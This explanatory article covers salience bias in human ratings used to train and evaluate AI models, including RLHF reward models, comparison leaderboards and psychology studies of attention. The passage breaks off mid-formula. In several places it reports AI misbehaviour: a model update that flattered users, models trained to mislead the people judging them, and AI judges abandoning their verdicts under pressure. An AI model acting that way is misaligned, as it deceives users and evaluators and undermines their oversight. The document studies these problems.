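# Salience bias in human ratings used to train and evaluate AI systems

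## How ratings train and rank AI systems, and what salience bias means

Companies that build AI systems ask people to judge what those systems produce. A person might pick the better of two answers to the same question, press a thumbs-up button, or score an answer against a checklist. Developers use these judgements to train language models, the text-generating programs behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, and to decide which of two models is better. A "rater" here is anyone whose judgement is recorded, whether a paid annotator, an expert or an ordinary user.

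Raters often work quickly, and some qualities of an answer are easier to notice than others. Salience bias is the tendency to give a feature too much weight because it draws attention. Psychologists have long studied how attention distorts judgement, and AI researchers have catalogued features that raters seem to overvalue, but few studies connect these two lines of research. Claims about salience bias in AI ratings therefore often rely on inference from related evidence.

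### From one comparison to a trained model

Suppose a shop owner pastes a supplier contract into a chatbot and asks for a letter ending the contract on 30 June. One answer is a short, plain letter with a note above it that the contract requires 60 days' notice, so the letter must go out by 1 May or the contract will renew for another year. The other is more polished, with a warmer, better-written letter, headings, a checklist of next steps and sensible advice on finding a new supplier, but it doesn't mention the notice period. An owner who sends that letter in mid-May will pay for another year. A rater sees the headings at once but has to read the pasted contract to find the notice clause.

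The rater sees the answers side by side and picks one. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes an early interface at the AI company Anthropic that offered eight grades of preference and no tie, but the developers reduced those grades to a win or a loss before training. So the record of the shop owner's case may hold only the contract, the two letters and the rater's choice of the polished one. Lambert also points out that the chosen answer only has to beat the other one on the screen, and both may be wrong.

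Developers then turn many such records into a score. They fit a reward model, usually a language model with its final layer swapped for one that outputs a single number, so that winners tend to get higher numbers than losers. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey written for statisticians, set out the usual assumption, which goes by the name of the Bradley-Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same request, then

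P(rater picks A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give an even chance of picking A, a one-point lead for A gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. The log odds of picking A equal A's score minus B's, so adding ten to every score changes no prediction. Fitting adjusts the reward model until these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible. The formula has no term for the rater's reasons. If two raters in three pick the polished letter, the best fit puts it about 0.7 points ahead, whether those raters weighed the missing warning and preferred the prose anyway or never saw the clause.

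In the last step, developers train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model only approximates the raters' judgments, and strong optimisation for its scores can lead the language model to produce text that exploits its errors. Developers therefore train the model to maximise its average score minus t times its distance from the starting model. The distance measures how far the model's probabilities over possible answers have moved, and t sets the strength of the penalty. A larger t keeps the model closer to its starting point but limits how much training can raise the score. At this step, a bias in the ratings becomes a bias in the model's behaviour, and training can enlarge it.

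The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces its origin to 2011 work on learning from preferences. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave it roughly its present shape. The researchers trained simulated robots and Atari players by having contractors compare pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long. A comparison took three to five seconds on average, and about an hour of this feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. A backflip is easy to rate because nearly everything that matters about it is visible on the screen. The contract letter is harder because what matters most about it is a date in someone else's small print.

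### Leaderboards, buttons and expert panels

Ratings also rank finished models. On compar:IA, a public comparison site run by the French government, a visitor types any request and two unnamed models answer side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation, react to individual messages or vote for one model overall. The site names the models only afterwards. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that the site had collected more than 250,000 votes by February 2026. The leaderboard uses the same Bradley-Terry formula, but with a score for each model instead of each answer. Its makers call the positions indicative because the votes depend on who visits and what they ask.

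The best-known site of this kind is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, which in February 2026 cited more than 5 million votes. According to Arena's *FAQ*, one advantage of Bradley-Terry is that it is easy to extend to include other features of the answers, and Arena uses this to adjust its rankings for style. Arena's operators evidently think style affects votes enough to need a correction.

A thumbs-up button gathers less information, because the user judges one answer without seeing an alternative. OpenAI has used such ratings both to test models on small groups of users and to train models. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* explains that the April 2025 update to GPT-4o added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward signal. The update made the model flatter its users, and OpenAI withdrew the update. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's diagnosis that the changes had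 weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. OpenAI had changed several things at once, so the episode cannot show how much the thumbs data contributed.

Expert grading, by contrast, produces few ratings, each made with care. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes panels of specialists and non-specialists who tested how far the model could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. They scored it on standard rubrics, which are written lists of what to look for and how to mark it.

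### What people still rate in 2026

Human comparisons once supplied most of the signal in this kind of training. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, describe how that changed. In the recipe of 2022 and 2023, developers trained a model on human demonstrations, then trained a reward model and used it for reinforcement learning. By 2024, open recipes had added "verifiable rewards", where a program checks whether the mathematics is right or the code runs. In 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek relied mainly on large-scale training with such checks to build its R1 model. Many 2026 recipes train specialist models and then merge their skills into one model.

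AI judges now do much of the comparing too, largely because they are cheap. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, put the cost of a human preference label at about $1.30, compared with one to two cents for an example that AI models both wrote and judged. They trained three open models on each kind of data and found that human data never won at the same budget. It became competitive on helpfulness only at $13,000, and was still not competitive on summarisation at that budget. However, the results were scored by an AI judge, which may favour the same kinds of answers as the AI that labelled the training data. Two of the researchers checked the judge by hand on 100 comparisons and found that it agreed with each of them roughly as often as they agreed with each other.

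People still judge the outputs that no program can check. Liu and colleagues note that automatic checks measure only a narrow part of quality, leaving out helpfulness, tone and style, so they treat these checks as a complement to human feedback. Anthropic still pays crowd workers for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, and *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, describes human feedback as central to this stage of training. Lambert says that no one outside the companies knows how the work is divided between people and machines for the newest models. AI judges are also evaluated against human judgements, so a judge that overlooked the same things as its human raters would look accurate.

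### What counts as salience bias

Readers notice some features of an answer at once, such as formatting, a confident tone, a bold idea or a spelling mistake. Other features take effort or time to notice, such as correctness, an error avoided or a benefit that comes later. Salience bias means giving a feature, good or bad, more weight than the chosen standard of value warrants, because it draws attention.

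The definition compares a rating with the rater's considered judgement, which is the verdict they would give after examining everything relevant under the intended criterion. How much polish ought to count depends on that criterion. A rater who is told to judge prose, reads the notice clause and still picks the polished letter has made no mistake. But if the rater is told to pick the letter that serves the owner best, and would have switched on learning of the clause, then the headings and warm tone influenced the choice more than they should have.

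Salience bias can lower ratings as well as raise them, because faults can be striking too. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, tested this with planted flaws. They had the model GPT-4 write answers to 40 everyday questions, some correct and some with spelling, grammatical or factual errors, and corrected the set by hand. Then 377 crowd workers made 5,280 comparisons between pairs of answers, and 20 people with master's degrees from English-speaking countries judged a sample of 200. Wu and Aji converted the choices into Elo ratings, a scale used in chess, where a higher number means more wins. The table shows how many points each flaw lowered the rating, compared with a correct answer of about 100 words.

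| Difference from the correct answer | Points lost, crowd workers | Points lost, expert annotators |
|---|---|---|
| One minor factual error | 17 | 25 |
| Spelling errors | 50 | 24 |
| Several minor factual errors | 59 | 138 |
| Several major factual errors | 66 | 270 |
| Grammatical errors | 76 | 54 |
| Half the length, no errors | 121 | 133 |

The crowd workers penalized spelling mistakes about three times as heavily as a minor factual error, and bad grammar slightly more than several major factual errors. The major errors were obvious, such as a recommendation to drink ten cups of coffee a day as a cure for stress. The expert annotators, who had the same instructions, penalized major factual errors five times as heavily as bad grammar.

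These effects were measured directly, and because the researchers planted the flaws, they knew which answers were correct. The role of attention, however, is an inference. Wu and Aji concluded from the pattern that crowd workers seldom checked facts, but they did not record what anyone read, and some workers may have noticed the factual errors but objected more to the grammar. The ten-point gap between grammatical errors and major factual ones is also small, equivalent to about 51 wins in 100 comparisons. The difference between crowd workers and experts is much larger, though the expert figures come from far fewer comparisons.

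### Noise, agreement and position

Raters also disagree for no systematic reason. When two members of Banerjee and colleagues' team labelled the same comparisons, they agreed on 80% of those about helpfulness and 60% of those about summaries. Random error of this sort makes a result less clear but doesn't reverse it, and collecting more ratings averages it out. Christiano and colleagues allowed for it in their reward model by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answered at random. If 80% of attentive raters would choose the plain letter, the assumption lowers that share to 77%, which is still a majority.

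Salience bias pushes many raters in the same direction, so more ratings only make the wrong answer look more certain. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes a similar point about psychological strain: if raters share a state of mind, their errors are correlated and the reward model learns them as signal. The paper offers this as a hypothesis and does not test it on raters directly. High agreement among raters therefore does not prove good judgement, though low agreement is still worth knowing about. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review that found no agreement figures in the methods sections of most major RLHF papers.

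*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some ratings may express no preference. A rater with no view might guess, which adds noise, or might fall back on the most visible difference between the responses, which would be salience bias.

Sycophancy differs from salience bias. Lambert defines it as over-agreeing with a user's stated beliefs, or flattering the user, even at the expense of the truth. Raters who reward sycophancy like what the answer says about them or their opinions, and they might still like it after reading carefully. The two can overlap, since a compliment in the opening line is both noticeable and pleasant, but in principle an experiment can separate them. A preference for agreement should reverse when raters with the opposite opinion judge the same text, while a salience effect should change when researchers make one part of the text more noticeable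 without changing the content.

Position effects occur when an answer's place on the screen influences its rating. In Wu and Aji's study, the expert annotators leaned towards the second answer, while the two AI judges leaned towards the first. Wu and Aji showed every pair in both orders, which balances out position effects but not the effects of headings or typos, because those stay with the answer in either order.

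### Length as a possible symptom

Researchers have studied length more than any other feature. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 29,347 ratings, on a scale of 1 to 100, that 1,396 people gave to answers from 21 models. Among answers to the same request, one standard deviation of extra length was associated with 5.56 more points, and lists and headings with 1.93 more. Refusals and disclaimers such as "as an AI" were associated with 2.14 fewer, a small example of a striking feature counting against an answer.

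Length is salient because anyone can see it before reading a word, and the people in this dataset tended to perceive longer answers as more factual and informative. But these are associations, since nobody lengthened an answer while keeping its content the same. The median answer had only 57 words, so another sentence may well have been useful. Personal taste also mattered, as people who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight. Length bias reflects salience bias only to the extent that raters reward length beyond what the extra words are worth. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) comes closer to showing this. Its evaluators treated dense answers with many references as better, whether or not the references were credible or relevant, and they missed factual errors.

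Raters are not to blame for every long-winded model. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) took ordinary answers and exaggerated one surface feature at a time, for instance by padding a concise answer with redundant phrases. Across the features tested, the presence of a feature correlated at +0.36 with the preferences of trained models and at −0.12 with those of people. The human choices in the training data did contain an imbalance that the models could learn, but the models relied on it in cases where most people, when shown both answers, preferred the original to the padded one.

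## Deciding what a rating should measure

Someone has to choose a standard before anyone can call a rating biased. For the supplier contract, a successful letter could be one that has no mistakes (checked correctness), one that a careful reader would pick (considered judgement), one that actually ends the contract on 30 June (measured outcome), or one that leaves the owner still pleased in August (later satisfaction). These standards often agree, but they can also favour different letters.

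### Four standards and what they cost

Checked correctness measures whether an answer's statements are true or its code runs, as judged by a program, a reference answer or an expert. It suits tasks where someone can establish the right answer, and approval is a poor substitute for it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) describes a study in which 35 people judged a model's answers to questions and were paid $3 for a right verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. They did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF. They approved the answers from after RLHF more often, although those answers were no more often correct, and they made more mistakes in judging them.

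Someone has to establish the right answers before a checklist can be used, and the checklist covers only what its author thought to include. The polished letter contains no false statements, and both letters would pass a checklist that covers names, dates and the contract number. Only an item about notice terms would distinguish them, and its author would have to read the notice clause before writing it.

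A rater making a considered judgement can weigh omissions, tone and usefulness together, so this approach suits letters, summaries and advice. It takes reading time and often expertise, and it misses whatever the rater cannot see. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which people without specialist knowledge answered exam questions with an AI model's help. When they overrode the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

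More time doesn't reliably help either. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) found almost no correlation (0.099) between how long people took to judge and how accurate they were. Hard cases probably take longer, which could hide some benefit of care. Still, people given retrieved evidence or AI explanations were often confident in wrong judgements.

A measured outcome is what happened after someone used the answer. It can reveal errors that every reader overlooked, and it is worth choosing when the result comes soon and someone can count it. Measuring it requires waiting, tracking people and following enough cases to average out luck. Suppose the supplier charges £4,000 a year and one owner in five would leave the letter until May. The missing warning then costs £800 per owner on average, but a study that followed only three owners would have about an even chance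 of finding no loss. Measured outcomes also leave out anything nobody counts, such as an hour of worry. A hindsight rating, which the rater gives after seeing the result, mixes outcome and judgement.

To measure later satisfaction, the developer asks users weeks or months afterwards whether they are glad of the answer. This suits companionship, coaching and entertainment, where the user's own view of the experience is much of the point. But the developer has to reach people again, and the users who reply may differ from those who don't. People also judge an experience differently in memory than while it lasts. A worse problem for practical advice is that users have no memory of a loss the advice prevented.

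Suppose the owner asks for the letter in March. The table shows which letter is better by each standard for an owner who sends letters at once, and for one who would wait until mid-May unless warned. These results are inferences from the story, and nobody has measured them.

| Standard | Owner sends it at once | Owner would wait until mid-May |
|---|---|---|
| Checked correctness, notice terms not on the checklist | Tie | Tie |
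| Checked correctness, notice terms on the checklist | Plain letter | Plain letter |
| Considered judgement | Plain letter | Plain letter |
| Measured outcome | Tie, as the contract ends either way | Plain letter, which saves a year's fees |
| Later satisfaction | Probably the polished letter | Plain letter, if the owner connects the extra bill with the polished one |

The verdict by considered judgement is the same in both columns because the rater doesn't know which kind of owner is asking. The prompt owner got a nicer letter and useful advice on new suppliers, and never learned of the risk. A rater who picks the polished letter is therefore wrong by considered judgement, even though prompt owners would favour that letter in a survey.

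Developers face the same decision when they choose which version of a model to release. According to Lambert's textbook, the makers of Olmo 3, an open model, preferred a version that scored higher in mathematics, coding and reasoning over versions that did best on chat tests marked by AI judges.

### Is a preference for style a mistake?

Many people who build these systems would say that headings and a warm tone are part of what the owner gets. Lambert calls style "a never-ending source of human value" and thinks it is inseparable from the information it carries. An owner who gives up on a dense page won't find the notice period in it, even if the page is correct. On this view, raters who reward clear layout are recognizing real quality, which researchers leave out when they subtract layout from the score.

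Voting data give the objection some support. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 votes from compar:IA, the French comparison site. A one-standard-deviation increase in the number of code blocks, the boxes that set program text apart from prose, was associated with 13.1% higher odds of winning in programming requests but 6.1% lower odds in writing requests. Voters who simply liked eye-catching formatting would presumably favour it in both. This evidence is only suggestive, because they sorted requests into tasks using keyword rules they had not validated. They also found that rankings adjusted for style matched capability tests no better than the raw rankings did.

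Warmth is harder to assess because researchers disagree about how it affects a model. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five models to sound warmer and found error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher on tasks where mistakes matter. The warmer models were also more likely to endorse users' false beliefs, especially when the user sounded sad.

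Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) replied in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that this kind of training could do the damage whatever the tone. They trained models on 15,870 chat conversations, once in the original wording and once rewritten to be warm. Both versions lowered a Llama model's score on a test of truthfulness from 0.74 to 0.65. On school mathematics, the original wording lowered its score from 0.39 to 0.25, while the warm version raised it to 0.41. These results are good evidence that warmth does not cause all of the damage.

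The same experiments show that the value of warmth depends on the task. An AI judge's average mark for the Llama model's counselling answers rose from 3.47 to 4.28 after the model was trained to be warm. But when Shi and colleagues instructed another model, GPT-4o-mini, to be warm in every answer, its accuracy on trivia questions fell from 0.732 to 0.620. A standard that gives warmth equal credit in a bereavement chat and a tax question will be wrong for at least one of them. These results come from testing models, so they don't measure how much weight human raters give to warmth.

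Style has value, as the objection says, but raters can still give a valuable feature too much weight. Suppose three headings help the owner find things in a long answer, and further headings add nothing. A rater who gives one point per heading is right about an answer with three, but gives an answer with twelve headings nine points it hasn't earned, which may be enough to outweigh a missing warning. Headings get too much weight when the next one adds more to the rating than it adds to the answer's value under the chosen standard.

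Length seems to follow a curve of this shape. Zilinskas and colleagues found that an extra standard deviation of length was associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning among shorter answers, but 6.3% higher odds among longer ones. Voters evidently don't reward length without limit, but we can't use their votes to judge whether they stop at the right point, because those votes are what we are trying to evaluate.

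Steyvers and colleagues showed people AI answers with explanations of different lengths, asked how likely each answer was to be correct, and compared those ratings with whether the answers were correct. Long explanations, with medians of 64 to 115 words depending on the model, made people more confident than bare answers of about nine words, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, people scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare answers. A long explanation may still teach the reader something, but people treated the extra words as evidence that the answer was right when they were not. The experiment measured that overweighting directly, though it did not test whether attention was the cause.

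### When there may be no preference to distort

A more radical objection is that raters often have no settled preference for salience to distort. They may instead make up a verdict on the spot from whatever stands out. Psychologists and political scientists have taken this possibility seriously since the 1960s, when Philip Converse found that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart.

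Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, apply this research to AI ratings and divide responses into four kinds. A non-attitude is an answer from a rater who has no view but is required to respond, and Ghafouri and colleagues would discard it or give it less weight. A rater forms a constructed preference from whatever considerations happen to be salient, so it carries some information but may change with the wording. A measurement artifact comes from a fault in the procedure, such as a rater misreading the task. A genuine preference reflects the rater's values or tastes, even if these are not fully formed, and is the kind worth training on.

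The researchers looked for inconsistent ratings in two public datasets. In one of them, PRISM, people scored AI answers out of 100, and some scored the same answer more than once. In 44 cases, a person's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. The researchers classed 25 of these cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps seeing it as balanced at first and evasive later.

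These proportions describe only the inconsistent cases, so they don't mean that 57% of ratings are non-attitudes. The labels are also the researchers' interpretations, since nobody asked the raters what they were thinking.

In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests were. For three pairs of requests that the researchers chose as equivalent in meaning, 70.8% of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other, but 16.7% differed by more than 30. One pair asked how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. The version about "ignoring alarms" averaged 79.6 for harm, and the one about "suppressing automatic shutdown mechanisms" averaged 64.7. One person rated them 100 and 0. A vivid word may have caused the difference, which would be an example of salience bias, but the wordings differed in several ways.

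The more consistent half of raters scored requests as more harmful than the less consistent half did, by an average of 13.19 points. Removing the less consistent half would therefore raise the overall average by only about half that much, although the paper's summary describes the shift from filtering as over 13 points. According to the summary, filtering also changed the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. That figure comes from simulated panels of five raters with a cut-off at 50, where the label of a borderline request flips easily. In an appendix, 17 prompts flip when only the consistent half votes, and 11 flip when only the inconsistent half does.

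The consistency measure also has a weakness. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary across random sets of requests. Someone who separates mild privacy questions from grave ones will therefore look less consistent than someone who rates them all alike. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce better reward models.

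Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how firmly raters hold the choices they have just made. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. After some choices, a new page displayed one answer under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for reasons. Four times per person, the page instead showed the answer they had rejected. Participants pointed out the swap in 18 of 200 cases (9%), and 39 of the 50 never did. Psychologists call this choice blindness, a term from earlier experiments in which people did not notice that a researcher had swapped the photograph they had chosen.

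One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected answer as "specific and accurate" when it was swapped in. But 34.5% of the justifications matched the original choice, compared with 21% that matched the swapped answer, and most of the rest were too vague to trace. Many people apparently remembered what they had liked without noticing that the text had changed. The page also hid the other answer and gave no A or B label, whereas real rating tools often keep both answers in view. So the experiment shows that people often fail to notice a substitution, but they may still have had good reasons for their first choice.

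AI judges did not solve the problem. Wu told fifteen models that they had chosen the answer they had rejected. Nine accepted this at most 1.5% of the time when their earlier reasoning was still visible. Removing the reasoning raised the rate for one of these, DeepSeek-R1, from 1.5% to 51.7%. When Wu instead described the choice correctly but pressed for the other answer, the median model switched to it 91.4% of the time.

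A simpler test is to ask the same person again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people returned after three days to repeat comparisons between pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. They picked the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better, but with so few comparisons the difference could be due to chance.

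These results make it unsafe to treat a single rating as a person's settled preference. Unstable ratings can still be useful, since someone who picks one answer three times in four has a weak preference that a model can reasonably learn. Checked correctness and measured outcome also remain usable standards, because they don't depend on stable preferences. The contract requires 60 days' notice whatever the rater prefers. Considered judgement can also serve as a standard where careful reading would bring most people to the same verdict, as it probably would for the notice clause. It may not work for the Kanye West answer, because a rater could reflect for an hour and still see the reply both ways. In such cases "salience bias" has no clear meaning until someone decides which consideration should count.

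### Writing the standard down

Before collecting any ratings, a workable rule is to write an instruction precise enough for a stranger with time and the relevant documents to identify a wrong rating. "Pick the more helpful answer" is too vague because, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out, one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. They note that each rater may apply their own meaning consistently, so repeating questions won't reveal the difference. They recommend naming specific qualities, such as accuracy and completeness, and telling raters which takes priority.

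The instruction should specify whom the answer is meant to serve, the standard for choosing between answers, and how much style counts. It should also include a no-preference option so that raters don't have to invent a preference. For the two letters, it might read: "Read the contract first. Pick the letter more likely to end the contract on 30 June without extra fees, for an owner who may send it on any day before then. Consider layout and tone only if they help the owner do this, or to break a tie. If you still have no preference, mark 'no preference'."

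The team should date this instruction and store it with the ratings. If the team chooses the standard after seeing the results, it can call raters' preference for headings either a bias or a matter of taste, depending on which conclusion it prefers.

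## Why a feature that holds attention gets too much weight

Even with a precise instruction, raters have to divide their attention among the parts of an answer. When people judge a whole thing while thinking mostly about one part, they tend to give that part too much weight, an error psychologists call the focusing illusion. The main experiments asked people about happiness, second-hand books and chocolate, not AI outputs, so applying the results to AI ratings is an inference.

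### The California study

Schkade and Kahneman (1998), in *Does Living in California Make People Happy?*, surveyed 1,993 students at two universities in the Midwest and two in southern California. They randomly assigned some students to rate their own lives, and others to rate the life of a student with similar values and interests at one of the other universities. Students used an 11-point scale from −5 (extremely dissatisfied) to +5 (extremely satisfied). They rated life overall first, then 11 aspects of it, such as job prospects, social life and winter weather.

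Students in California and the Midwest rated their own lives almost equally, with a difference of 0.01 points after adjustment for demographic differences. But when rating someone else's life, both groups expected Californians to be happier, by 0.57 points among Midwestern students and 0.64 points among Californian students. These gaps are about 0.3 standard deviations, so the illusion was fairly mild.

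The students were right that Californians liked their weather more: they rated their satisfaction with their own climate 2.35 points higher than Midwesterners did, but this did not carry over into satisfaction with life. Schkade and Kahneman argue that people seldom think about the weather when they judge their own happiness, but think about it a great deal when they imagine life in another region. Consistent with this, students rated climate as more important for a person in the other region (3.28 on a five-point scale) than for a person in their own (3.06). The predicted gap in happiness also stopped being statistically significant once the researchers controlled for predicted satisfaction with climate.

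Factual errors are another possible explanation, besides attention. The students expected Californians to be 1.27 or 2.12 points more satisfied with their cultural opportunities, depending on who was predicting, when the real difference was 0.10. This mistaken belief accounted for the predicted gap in happiness as well as climate did. A person who overestimates how often students in Los Angeles go to concerts might give concerts a sensible weight and still overestimate how happy those students are.

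Schkade and Kahneman also tried to induce the illusion directly. Half the students read that the survey was about the effect of climate on well-being, and the other half read that it was about the well-being of students across the country. Mentioning climate didn't affect how important students thought it was, and Schkade and Kahneman call the attempt a failure. This suggests that merely mentioning a feature may not be enough to make people overweight it.

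A more direct prompt had a much larger effect in an earlier study that they cite. Students reported how happy they were and how many dates they had had in the past month. The correlation between the answers was 0.12 when the happiness question came first and 0.66 when the dating question came first. Squaring these correlations shows that dating would account for about 1% of the variation in happiness in the first case and 44% in the second. The effect is usually smaller than these famous figures suggest. In 2005 the psychologists Ulrich Schimmack and Shigehiro Oishi pooled studies of question order and found that its effect on life-satisfaction ratings was small on average.

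Knowledge may protect people against the illusion. Schkade and Kahneman asked 119 students how often people with paraplegia are in good and bad moods. Students who had never known anyone with paraplegia estimated bad moods at 43% and good moods at 32%. Those who had a friend or relative with paraplegia estimated bad moods at 20% and good moods at 53%. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but the pattern makes sense if knowing someone with paraplegia lets people see the ordinary parts of that person's life, which others forget to imagine.

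### Features that set options apart

Harvard undergraduates spend their last three years in one of 12 houses, which the university assigns at random. Some houses are central and beautiful, and others are distant and ugly. Students enter the lottery with their closest friends, and every house has its own dining hall and social life.

Dunn, Gilbert and Wilson (2011), in *If money doesn't make you happy*, describe their 2003 study of this lottery. First-year students said that location and room size would matter less to their happiness than friends and community, but their predictions of how happy they would be in each of the 12 houses mostly followed location and architecture. Among students already living in the houses, happiness was related to the quality of social life and not to the quality of the building. Wilson and Gilbert (2005), in *Affective Forecasting*, report that students expected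 to be much happier in desirable houses than in undesirable ones, but a year later the residents of both were almost equally happy.

Harvard assigned the houses at random, so happier students could not have picked the better buildings or avoided them. Some of the error may still come from how students understood the question. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) raise this problem about such predictions in general in *Accuracy and artifact*.

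Dunn and colleagues suggest that comparing options draws attention to their differences. Focusing on differences is often sensible, because if every house offers friends and community, a student might as well choose the better building. But the students wrongly expected the building to make them much happier.

Likewise, if two AI answers are equally accurate and complete, a rater can reasonably choose the one with the better layout. Giving layout too much weight does harm when the answers also differ in something more important, or when the rater has to say how much better one answer is. It can also distort scores when raters pick the right answer. If a trivial difference in layout persuades nearly all of them, the reward model learns to score the two answers far apart.

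### Judging side by side and judging alone

*The Evaluability Hypothesis* (Hsee, 1996) showed that people can prefer one option when they judge the options side by side (joint evaluation) and another when each person judges only one (separate evaluation). Hsee asked 116 students to imagine shopping for a second-hand music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover.

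Students who saw both dictionaries were willing to pay $27 for the larger one and $19 for the smaller one. Students who saw only one were willing to pay $20 if it was the larger and $24 if it was the smaller. The reversal was statistically significant, but the $4 gap among students who saw only one dictionary could be due to chance (p = 0.1).

Hsee argues that some features are hard to evaluate alone. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can see that a torn cover is bad. A second dictionary gives them something to compare the number of entries with. Hsee (1998) found a similar pattern with dinnerware. People who saw only a set of 24 intact pieces valued it more highly than other people valued a set with those same 24, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. People who saw both sets valued the larger one more highly.

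In these experiments, comparison helped people give proper weight to a feature that draws little attention, but it can also exaggerate differences. In *Distinction Bias*, Hsee and Zhang (2004) asked 249 students to imagine that they had written a book of poems and were selling it on campus. Some students predicted how they would feel about each of four sales figures considered together, while others considered only one figure. The table shows the average answers on a scale from 1 (extremely unhappy) to 9 (extremely happy).

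| Copies sold | Students who compared all four figures | Students who saw one figure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.66 | 2.18 |
| 80 | 3.34 | 7.14 |
| 160 | 6.26 | 7.57 |
| 240 | 8.54 | 7.86 |

Students rated selling 240 copies 5.2 points higher than selling 80 when they compared the figures, but only 0.7 points higher when each student saw just one figure. Both groups recognized that selling no copies would be bad. Hsee and Zhang conclude that comparison exaggerates differences of degree, while people can easily tell good from bad either way. However, students who rated four figures on the same nine-point scale may have spread out their answers just to show the order.

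People made real choices in another of their experiments, so spreading out answers can't explain its result. Students in China could recall a failure while eating a 15-gram chocolate, or recall a success while eating a 5-gram one. About 65% chose the failure and the larger chocolate. Other students received one combination without knowing about the alternative, and rated the experience from −4 to +4. Those who recalled a success averaged 2.41, compared with −0.71 for those who recalled a failure, and the larger chocolate gave no more pleasure than the smaller one.

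Some of the choosers were deciding for other students and were told to pick whatever would make those students happiest. They also chose the failure and the larger chocolate 65% of the time. They gave too much weight to the size of the chocolate despite having a clear standard, so clear rating instructions may not prevent salience bias in AI ratings either.

In *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, Anvari, Olsen and colleagues repeated two of Hsee and Zhang's experiments. They replicated the poetry-book result, but the *Distinction Bias* entry in FORRT's database of replications lists the overall outcome as mixed.

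The two modes sometimes produce the same judgments. When Hsee and Zhang replaced sales figures with a professor's grade from A to D, students gave almost the same answers in both modes, because they already knew what each grade meant. Similarly, a contract lawyer may not need a second letter for comparison to see that leaving out a notice period is serious. Such prior knowledge might also help explain why Wu and Aji's expert annotators penalized major factual errors so much more heavily than crowd workers did, though nobody has tested that explanation.

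It is also unclear whether separate or joint evaluation gives the right answer. Marginal Revolution's *On Preferring A to B, while also preferring B to A* (2018) repeats an example collected by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. One candidate for Congress would create 5,000 jobs but has a misdemeanour conviction, and the other would create 1,000 jobs and has a clean record. People tend to favour the candidate with the clean record when they evaluate each one separately, and the candidate who would create more jobs when they evaluate the two together. Whether the conviction gets too much weight in separate evaluation or too little in joint evaluation depends on what a representative ought to be like.

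### Overlooking what is absent

People also give too little weight to things nobody has mentioned. Schkade and Kahneman connect the focusing illusion to research on fault trees, diagrams of the possible causes of a failure. When people judged why a car might not start, they gave more weight to causes the diagram listed than to causes it left under "other".

People make a similar mistake when they imagine the future. Dunn and colleagues describe football fans at the University of Virginia who predicted how they would feel after a big game. Virginia won, and the next day the fans were much less happy than they had expected. Before predicting, another group imagined, hour by hour, what they would be doing on the Monday after the game. Their predictions were more moderate, apparently because the exercise reminded them of classes, meals and studying.

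In the supplier-contract example, the polished letter's most serious fault is that it omits the notice period. Nothing on the page looks wrong, so a rater who sees only that letter has to think of the notice period unprompted. A second letter with the same omission would not help, but a rater who reads the plain letter's note about the notice period can check whether the polished letter mentions it. So comparison should help raters notice an omission when one of the answers includes the missing item. The fault-tree and football studies make this plausible, but neither tested it on AI answers.

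### Two economic models

Economists have turned these ideas into formulas. In a model that Botond Kőszegi and Adam Szeidl published in 2013, people give more weight to a feature when the available options differ more on it. For two options A and B,

felt advantage of A = sum over features of g(d) × (value of A − value of B)

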